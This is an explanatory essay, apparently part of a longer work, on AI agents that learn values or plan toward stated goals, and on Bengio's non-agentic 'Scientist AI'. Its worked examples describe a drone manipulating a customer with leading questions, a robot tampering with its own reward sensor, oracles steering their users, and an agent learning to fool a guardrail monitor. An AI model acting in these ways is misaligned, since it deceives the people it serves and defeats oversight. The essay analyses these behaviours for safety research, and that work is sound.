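*Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who wants it either at the office or at home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to the office and 40% to home. A correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Flying to the home subtracts 0.3 because it is further away, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

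| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Fly to the office without asking | 0.60 |
| Ask where to go, then go there | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.78 |
| Ask a leading question that always gets the answer "office", if the drone counts the answer as proof | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Ask the same leading question, if the drone counts the answer as worthless | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 |

The drone asks for instructions because it predicts that it will do better if it learns what the customer wants. It doesn't need to receive a reward to do this. But if its rule for learning values accepts answers to leading questions, its best plan is to ask one that makes the customer appear to want whatever is easiest to provide.

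This is a case of motivated value selection (Armstrong, 2015), in which an agent that expects to learn its values has a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong worked out when some types of agents face this problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely. One way to make an agent indifferent is to offset whatever it would gain or lose when its values change. If the drone got the same score whether the answer was "office" or "home", it would have no reason to prefer one answer.

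No computer can examine every possible future, so Dewey's agent, like AIXI, is a definition rather than a program. Its designers would have to choose the pool of utility functions and the rule for deciding what counts as evidence for each, and a bad rule could do as much harm as a bad reward.

### A utility function that refers to the world

Hibbard said in 2003 that a ban on reinforcement learning would eliminate intelligence, but his position had changed by 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) treats the reinforcement learner, whose observations include a reward, as only one type of agent, and recommends a different one. This agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model.

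Hibbard explained the idea with his dogs. He can't see them as he writes. Since he can't hear them either, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and from this he judges that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film in the evening, what he sees and hears will have little to do with the world around him, but his judgment of the dogs' happiness will not change. He cares about the dogs in his model of the world, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

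Like AIXI, the agent favours short programs, but it adopts only the single most probable one, which may itself contain chance events:

weight of a program = chance it gave to the observations × 2<sup>−length</sup>

Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 assigns this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin assigns it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, the agent adopts it. After a longer run of mostly 1s, the agent would switch to the other program.

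The agent cannot observe everything in its model, so it averages utility over the possible states, weighted by their probability. If the model gives a 90% probability that the dogs are resting, which has a utility of 1, and a 10% probability that they are shut out in the rain, which has a utility of 0.2, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Planning towards a stated goal has an advantage over maximizing a reward signal when the AI can tamper with that signal. Suppose a greenhouse robot has to keep a flower bed moist and uses a soil sensor to detect whether the bed is wet. It can water the bed, which works 90% of the time, with an effort penalty of 0.10, or put the sensor in a cup of water, which always produces a wet reading, with a penalty of 0.02. A reward signal assigns a value of 1 to a wet reading, while a utility function over the world assigns it to wet soil.

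| Plan | Chance of a wet reading | Chance of wet soil | Score with the reward signal | Score with the utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the bed | 90% | 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Put the sensor in a cup | 100% | 0% | 1.00 − 0.02 = 0.98 | 0.00 − 0.02 = −0.02 |

Both versions of the robot have the same world model and predict the same results. The version with the reward signal uses the cup. The version with the utility function waters the bed, because it gains nothing from a false reading and would lose the information it needs to water properly the next day.

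This result depends on the robot knowing what "wet soil" refers to. If nobody has ever moved the sensor, wet soil and wet readings have always occurred together, and either could be what the designers meant. Suppose the robot assigns probability c to the reading being what they meant. Watering still scores 0.80, since it produces both, but the cup now scores c − 0.02, so tampering scores higher again once c exceeds 0.82.

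Hibbard recognised that designers have to write an agent's utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. He proposed that they supply specifications for the agent to match later to parts of its learned model. For example, they might specify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He therefore expected the method to work for agents that people design for the physical world, but not in arbitrary environments.

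Hibbard also gave the agent a separate training utility function, which motivates it to explore and learn before it has a usable model. The agent switches to its mature utility function once its predictions are accurate enough, but it can use both if it needs to keep learning. This answers for his own agent the question he had asked in 2003 about Yudkowsky's.

Hibbard did not build a working system, but he used two simple examples to show that such agents avoid deluding themselves. He noted that this was not a proof for a whole class of agents. He did prove, under some usual assumptions, that an agent able to change its own utility function will choose not to. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about his Friendly machine ten years earlier.

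### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, describes both perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. If someone expects to be warm and feels cold, they can change the expectation or put on a coat. To get purposeful behaviour from this, the theory treats the observations an agent prefers as the ones it expects. The agent gives each plan a score:

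score of a plan = average log of the preferred probability of what the plan would bring about + expected information gain

The preferred probability is how strongly the agent "expects" an outcome in this special sense. It is separate from the agent's ordinary prediction of what the plan will do. Information gain is how much the agent would learn about the world by following the plan.

A reward can be turned into a preference of this kind by making each outcome's preferred probability proportional to exp(reward), where exp is the exponential function. Taking the logarithm gives back the reward minus a constant:

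log preferred probability = reward − log(sum of exp(reward) over all outcomes)

| Outcome | Reward | exp(reward) | Preferred probability | Its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No food | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | −2.41 |
| A snack | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | −1.41 |
| A meal | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | −0.41 |

Each logarithm is the reward minus 2.41, so the gaps between the outcomes are unchanged. A guaranteed snack scores −1.41, and so does an even chance of a meal or nothing, just as both have an expected reward of 1. If the plans have the same number of steps, subtracting the constant doesn't change which one scores highest. Conversely, the logarithm of any preferred probability can serve as a reward. Apart from the information gain, the agent is maximising expected reward, written as log probabilities.

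Preferences about observations also don't solve the greenhouse problem. If the robot "expects" a wet reading, the cup is still the surest way to get one. A designer can avoid this by stating the preferences in terms of the soil. This amounts to Hibbard's remedy, and it again requires the robot to identify which part of its model represents the soil.

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing program that researchers at the company VERSES and several universities built on these principles. The program divides each screen image into objects, groups them into types, and learns simple motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing. It also learns what happens when objects meet. When its model can't explain a new event, the program adds a component to it, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant components. To choose its actions, it predicts the results of many sequences of moves.

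AXIOM still uses the game's reward. Its model learns to predict points as well as the movements of objects, and it rates plans more highly if they make a high reward likely. The developers compared it on ten simple games of their own design with two reinforcement learners, the model-free BBF and DreamerV3, which uses a world model. The figures are each program's total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows AXIOM without the bonus for information gain.

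| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

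By its developers' own averages, AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, matched the better one in Aviate and Jump, and did worse than both in Cross and Drive. The developers write, however, that it did at least as well as both in every game. Its lead in Gold and Hunt is large, and it needed at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

Information gain, the part of the score that does not reduce to reward, helped less than the theory might suggest. AXIOM's average was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The developers explain that seeking information leads the program into situations where it loses points. Most of AXIOM's speed probably comes from its built-in assumptions about objects, which the developers list as a limitation. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn such facts about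 objects from the screen, and they improved with more practice on the games where they had seemed to learn nothing.

### Planning towards a photograph

LeCun, who compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, has proposed a machine that learns a world model by watching and then plans with it. He and other researchers, most of them at Meta, tested part of this design on robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

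They trained the system in two stages. In the first, they gave a network more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden, and trained it to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts. Another copy of the network produced that description from the full video. Because the network predicted this description instead of individual pixels, it could capture things like the path of a moving object and leave out details like the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

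In the first stage, the network learns what tends to happen, but not what a robot's own movements will cause. So in the second stage, the researchers trained a smaller network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's position, orientation and how far its gripper was open. This network learned to predict the description of the next frame from the description of the current one and the arm's movement. The recordings included both successes and failures, but the researchers did not label them as such or give the network any information about the task or rewards.

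To use the arm, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It converts the photograph and the current camera image into descriptions.
2. It samples many possible movements at random and predicts the description that each would lead to.
3. It measures how far each prediction is from the description of the photograph.
4. It samples again around the best movements, and repeats this several times.
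5. It carries out the first movement of the best plan, looks at the new camera image and starts again.

The distance in the third step takes the place of reward:

cost of a plan = distance between the predicted description and the goal's description

The researchers tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three tests, the arm reached to within 4 centimetres of a target point in space. It could also grasp, carry and put down unfamiliar objects. Assran and colleagues report a higher success rate on these tasks than for either of two alternatives, though each rate is an average over only ten attempts. Success depended partly on the object, because the arm could pick up a cup by putting one finger inside the rim but had to open its gripper by just the right amount to pick up a box.

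One alternative was Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The other used Cosmos, a model that generates video, to predict the result of each movement. Cosmos reached its target 80% of the time but was weaker at handling objects, and it took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds while considering ten times as many possible movements at each step. None of the three systems learned from reward, so the tests don't show how a reinforcement learner would have done on the same tasks.

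People also did some of the planning. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the system needed three photographs. The first showed the gripper holding the object, the second the object near its destination, and the third the final result. The system worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. People therefore supplied what Yudkowsky calls the subgoals as well as the supergoal, which removes much of the credit-assignment problem, as the light did for the lock that needs 20 correct choices.

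*World Models*, a survey from June 2026, cites these tests as an example of robot planning without task-specific training or reward. That is accurate, but planning towards a photograph has limits. A picture of a cup on a shelf doesn't show whether a chipped cup is acceptable, or whether the lamp in the background matters. In principle, a robot could also get a good match by holding the photograph in front of its camera, as in Ring and Orseau's argument about goal-seeking agents. An arm that plans a few centimetres ahead won't find this shortcut, but a more capable planner might.

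LeCun's full design, published in 2022, has a more permanent source of goals than a photograph. A fixed "intrinsic cost" would measure the machine's discomfort, and engineers could use it to build in basic drives. A second, trainable part would learn to predict future discomfort, doing the same job as a value estimate. The intrinsic cost would be close to what Hibbard meant by an initial reinforcement value, except that the machine would apply it to imagined futures as well as real ones.

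### What remains when the reward is gone

These designs still depend on values, because a planner needs a standard for choosing between actions. People have to supply that standard, either directly or through a rule for learning it. Without a photograph of the goal, V-JEPA 2 can still predict where the arm will go, but it can't choose where to move the arm. Yudkowsky's machine would still have beliefs about what leads to what if its supergoal were removed, but it would have no basis for treating any outcome as desirable.

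Three of the designs remove the reward channel, a signal that arrives from outside and that the machine could learn to control. AXIOM keeps even that. Removing the channel is worthwhile because it can make tampering pointless in the greenhouse, where it would otherwise be the best plan. It also lets a designer change the goal without retraining the machine, as when someone gives the robot arm a new photograph.

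The drawback is that a stated goal's meaning depends entirely on the machine's learned model. Hibbard's inspector would find it easier to read a supergoal, or look at a photograph, than to reconstruct what a long history of rewards had taught the machine. But to predict what the machine would do, the inspector would still have to find out which part of the model it had matched to words like "human" and "happy".

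## AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals

A machine built without a goal or a reward would predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is the safest way to build very capable AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called such a machine a "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

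### Oracles and tools

AI safety researchers have long discussed oracles, machines that only answer questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control one. As Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), work on oracles usually tried to contain a super-intelligence that someone had already built. Bengio instead wants to train a machine that is unlikely to form preferences.

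Containing an AI doesn't remove its goals. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen lists several problems that Bostrom raised in 2014. An oracle that wanted to give correct answers might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or use its answers to make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. Even a harmless oracle could give its owner dangerous power.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent and a tool can both calculate which action would score highest. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only shows it to the user. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, because it isn't programmed to choose what it displays in order to maximise anything.

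The calculation can still produce a dangerous plan. Armstrong noted that the tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks for the best plan within their resources, that plan may be to let the AI act, since the AI is one of those resources. The Scientist AI avoids part of this problem because its basic task is to estimate probabilities rather than search for the best action.

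### How a Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses them to answer questions.

The world model weighs theories much as AIXI weighs programs, by how short they are and how well they fit the data. Hibbard's 2011 agent adopted only the most probable theory, but the Scientist AI would average over all the plausible ones:

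probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory × probability it gives the answer)

Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are harmful together. One theory has a probability of 60% and implies a 1% chance of harm. Another has a probability of 40% and implies a 50% chance. The probability of harm is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 21%. A machine that used only the more likely theory would report 1%.

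To teach a neural network to propose good theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it as a generative flow network, which learns to propose each theory with probability proportional to its score. If three theories score 4, 3 and 1, a network trained to maximise the score will always propose the first. A flow network will also propose the others, choosing the three theories 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time.

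Researchers in this field call that score a reward, so the Scientist AI still uses reward, though not for what happens in the world. The score depends only on a theory and a fixed set of data. This matters for safety because the machine can't raise the score by changing anything outside the computer.

The inference machine would learn largely from examples generated by the world model. Suppose that, in the world model, it rains on 20% of mornings, rain leaves the grass wet 90% of the time, and sprinklers wet the grass on 10% of mornings without rain. If the model simulates 1,000 mornings, the grass will be wet on about 180 mornings with rain and about 80 without. A network trained on these examples will learn that wet grass means a 69% chance of rain (180 ÷ 260), even though the world model doesn't explicitly include that figure.

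Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but strong play requires a large network, which can train on simulated games. They expect that the world is also easier to describe than to answer questions about, so the machine should need less real data than a language model. This is plausible for physics, but less so for languages or legal systems, which are full of exceptions that nobody could derive from a short theory. They also acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on small theories in narrow fields.

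### Imitating people and explaining them

Language models that have only been pretrained come closer to this idea than any other system in wide use. In a 2022 essay, "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus compared such a model to a simulator that can run many characters. The model can continue a nurse's diary and then a swindler's letter without carrying the characters' aims over from one text to the next.

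Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. But if a user puts a goal in the prompt, the model will write what a person with that goal would probably have written. Branwen says he thought the danger of agents emerging inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, imitated agents.

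A model that imitates people also repeats their errors and lies. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The AI is supposed to treat what people write as behaviour to explain.

Bengio and colleagues describe how this might work in their 2026 paper. A process called contextualization would turn most texts into records of the form "this author wrote X on this date". It would state only direct measurements, finished computations and proofs as plain facts. During training, the system would have to consider the truth of X as one possible explanation for why the author wrote it, alongside others such as a wish to deceive.

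Suppose 90% of dams like a certain company's are safe. The company would call its dam safe 99% of the time if it was, and 80% of the time if it wasn't. To predict what the company will say, a text predictor needs only the chance that it will call the dam safe, which is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 97%. An engineer wants to know how likely the dam is to be safe given that the company has called it safe, which is (0.9 × 0.99) ÷ 0.971, or about 92%.

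The paper sets out requirements for contextualization but does not give a finished algorithm. It also assumes that a machine that has learned to separate truth from assertion in science will do so on subjects with few direct measurements, such as people's motives. Bengio and colleagues say this assumption needs testing.

### Why its designers expect no goals

According to the 2025 paper, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

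Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect that goals won't form by accident. The training data is fixed, so the machine can improve its score only by changing its parameters. Each question has a single correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained machine can't choose an answer for its effects. The machine also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across them. Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer, and ten extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024.

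The argument about length is the weakest. It applies to the theories that the machine generates, but a hidden aim could also form in the neural network that generates them, which isn't written as a short theory. Bengio replies that a network with limited computing power can't scheme without predicting less accurately. That counts against elaborate aims but not necessarily against simple ones.

The 2026 paper deals with the network directly. It proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

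chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy × the most that training can multiply that share

If the share were never more than one in a billion, and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper predicts a tiny share because serious harm would require many wrong answers that support each other. For example, if a harmful plan had to pass 20 safety checks, and each independently had a one in ten chance of wrongly approving it, the plan would pass all of them once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. But if all 20 checks relied on the same mistaken belief, it could pass them one time in ten. The proof takes the share and the multiplier as given, and the paper doesn't measure either for a real network.

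The multiplier should be small if training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that nobody selects the predictor based on what happened after people used its answers. Under this rule, developers can't choose between saved versions of the network on that basis, but they can add the observed results to the data for a later training run. The rule has to apply to the company as well as the algorithm, because a company that repeatedly retrained its predictor and kept the designs its customers liked would still be selecting for consequences, even if every run obeyed the rule.

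The paper also states that the bound covers only aims that arise inside a single predictor, not honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. The bound measures danger by the best estimate the data allows, which may be wrong.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. In August 2025 LawZero announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

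By late 2026 the group had published plans, a safety argument and an experiment on other developers' models. LawZero's research page lists the 2025 paper and a non-technical overview but no working Scientist AI. The safety argument is in the 2026 paper, which the group announced in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

In the experiment, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching parts of it off or adding noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network at random during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such disturbances to recognise that it is being trained. The result is a useful warning about testing AI, but it isn't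 evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

### The forecast that causes a bank run

Even a predictor with no aims can affect the world when people read its answers. Suppose a government asks how likely a bank run is this week and publishes the forecast. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate if the first reassured customers enough that a run followed 5% of the time, and the second frightened them enough that a run followed 95% of the time.

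A common way to score forecasts is to penalize each one by the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is 5% and the event happens 5% of the time, the average penalty is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The table adds a third forecast, 20%, which worries people enough to push the chance of a run above 20%.

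| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Scoring a predictor on outcomes does not favour a 5% forecast of a bank run over a 95% forecast. If a forecast of 99% led to a run 99% of the time, its penalty would be only 0.0099. Training on these scores would then push the predictor towards causing a run, even if it had no goals.

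Training on fixed data removes that push, because the score no longer depends on what happens after publication. But there are still two correct answers, and nothing in the training determines which one the machine gives.

One solution is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. This question has only one correct answer, because an unread forecast can't affect the bank. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed training an oracle this way. A random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and only the erased answers count toward the oracle's score. Bengio and colleagues would put the assumption that nobody reads the answer into the question itself.

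The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has seen it. Suppose the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 20%. The machine correctly answers 20%, the government publishes it, and the chance rises to 40%. This problem matters a great deal for elections, epidemics and markets, where people most want to act on what they read, but not for tomorrow's rain, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The government also can't use the method to find out whether publishing a warning would help.

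The probability of a run given that nobody reads the forecast can also be undefined, because it is the probability of both together divided by the probability that nobody reads it. If the machine has learned that somebody always reads its forecasts, this is 0 ÷ 0, and training doesn't favour any answer over another. Erasing some forecasts at random would help, because some would then go unread.

The 2026 paper instead has the predictor estimate what would follow each possible announcement. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would remain accurate once published, using written criteria that are mainly about safety. In the example, it would publish 5%. This gives the government an accurate and harmless forecast, but someone has to specify that a bank run is bad. The preference that Bengio kept out of the predictor is therefore in the surrounding code, where an inspector can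 at least read it.

### Why agents might outcompete predictors

Branwen argues that people will abandon tools for agents even if tools are safer. His economic argument is that customers want results. For example, they would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions.

A person who has to approve each step also limits how fast a system can work:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ person's share of the time

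If a person's approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, and if it takes a tenth, the limit is ten times. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

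Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It can also improve its learning by deciding which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, and which parts of an input to examine closely. For example, a robot arm that moves at random may never grip an object, in which case a program that learns from recordings of those movements would never see a success. An agent could instead try its best guess, improve it, and try again.

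The comparison between the best agent and the best tool shows what is possible, but not what training will find with a given amount of computing. It also assumes, as Branwen says, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. His very broad list of useful actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than others. Language models learn attention while they learn to predict text, without pursuing any goal in the world. Calling this agency uses the word too broadly, as Hibbard did with "reinforcement", and a Scientist AI could use attention freely.

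The robot arm is a better example, because some knowledge comes only from trying things. But choosing what to try doesn't require reward, as the search for a metal's melting point showed. Bengio and colleagues want their machine to propose experiments based on how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty about the competing theories, and people would then run those experiments. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science. Bengio's plan keeps most of that advantage, since the machine still chooses what to investigate. But it is slower because the machine has to wait for people, so the dispute returns to economics.

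Predictors and agents may specialise rather than compete. A small agent could rely on a large predictor for most of its knowledge, so most of the computing would still go into prediction. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), as Branwen summarises it, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. According to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio rejects the claim that people need agents to benefit from AI, calling it a false choice.

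Bengio's 2025 paper nevertheless accepts that competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. It says the only solution is global coordination, which would be easier if people could get many of the benefits safely. Branwen is probably right about the pressure, then, but he and Bengio disagree about whether governments can resist it.

### A predictor inside a loop

Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program:

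1. The program asks what a competent person with a certain goal would do next.
2. It carries out the answer, for example by sending an email or running some code.
3. It adds the result to the next question and starts again.

Although the predictor hasn't changed and keeps no memory between questions, the whole system has a goal, a memory and the ability to act, so it has everything the 2025 paper considers necessary for dangerous agency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could build such a system deliberately or by accident, and say that preventing this will take laws and security measures as well as technical ones.

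Like a planner with a stated goal, this system has its goal written down. The steps towards that goal are harder to inspect, because they come from predictions of what a competent person would do, and competent people sometimes lie or seek power.

Bengio's main protection is to use the predictor as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, a Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. The guardrail could also block an action that breaks any plausible interpretation of a safety rule. He proposes using the Scientist AI this way even if other companies keep building agents with reinforcement learning. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he also described non-agentic AI as a possible starting point for building safe agents.

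A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 100 actions that each have a 0.9% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − 0.991<sup>100</sup>, or about 60%. The guardrail would have to evaluate whole plans to limit the total risk, but an agent may not reveal its whole plan.

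Bengio also says the guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it checks, so someone would have to train a Scientist AI on the scale of the most capable agents. Developers would have to be careful about using the guardrail to train agents, because an agent rewarded for the guardrail's approval could learn to fool it, just as Byrnes's agent could learn to lie more carefully.
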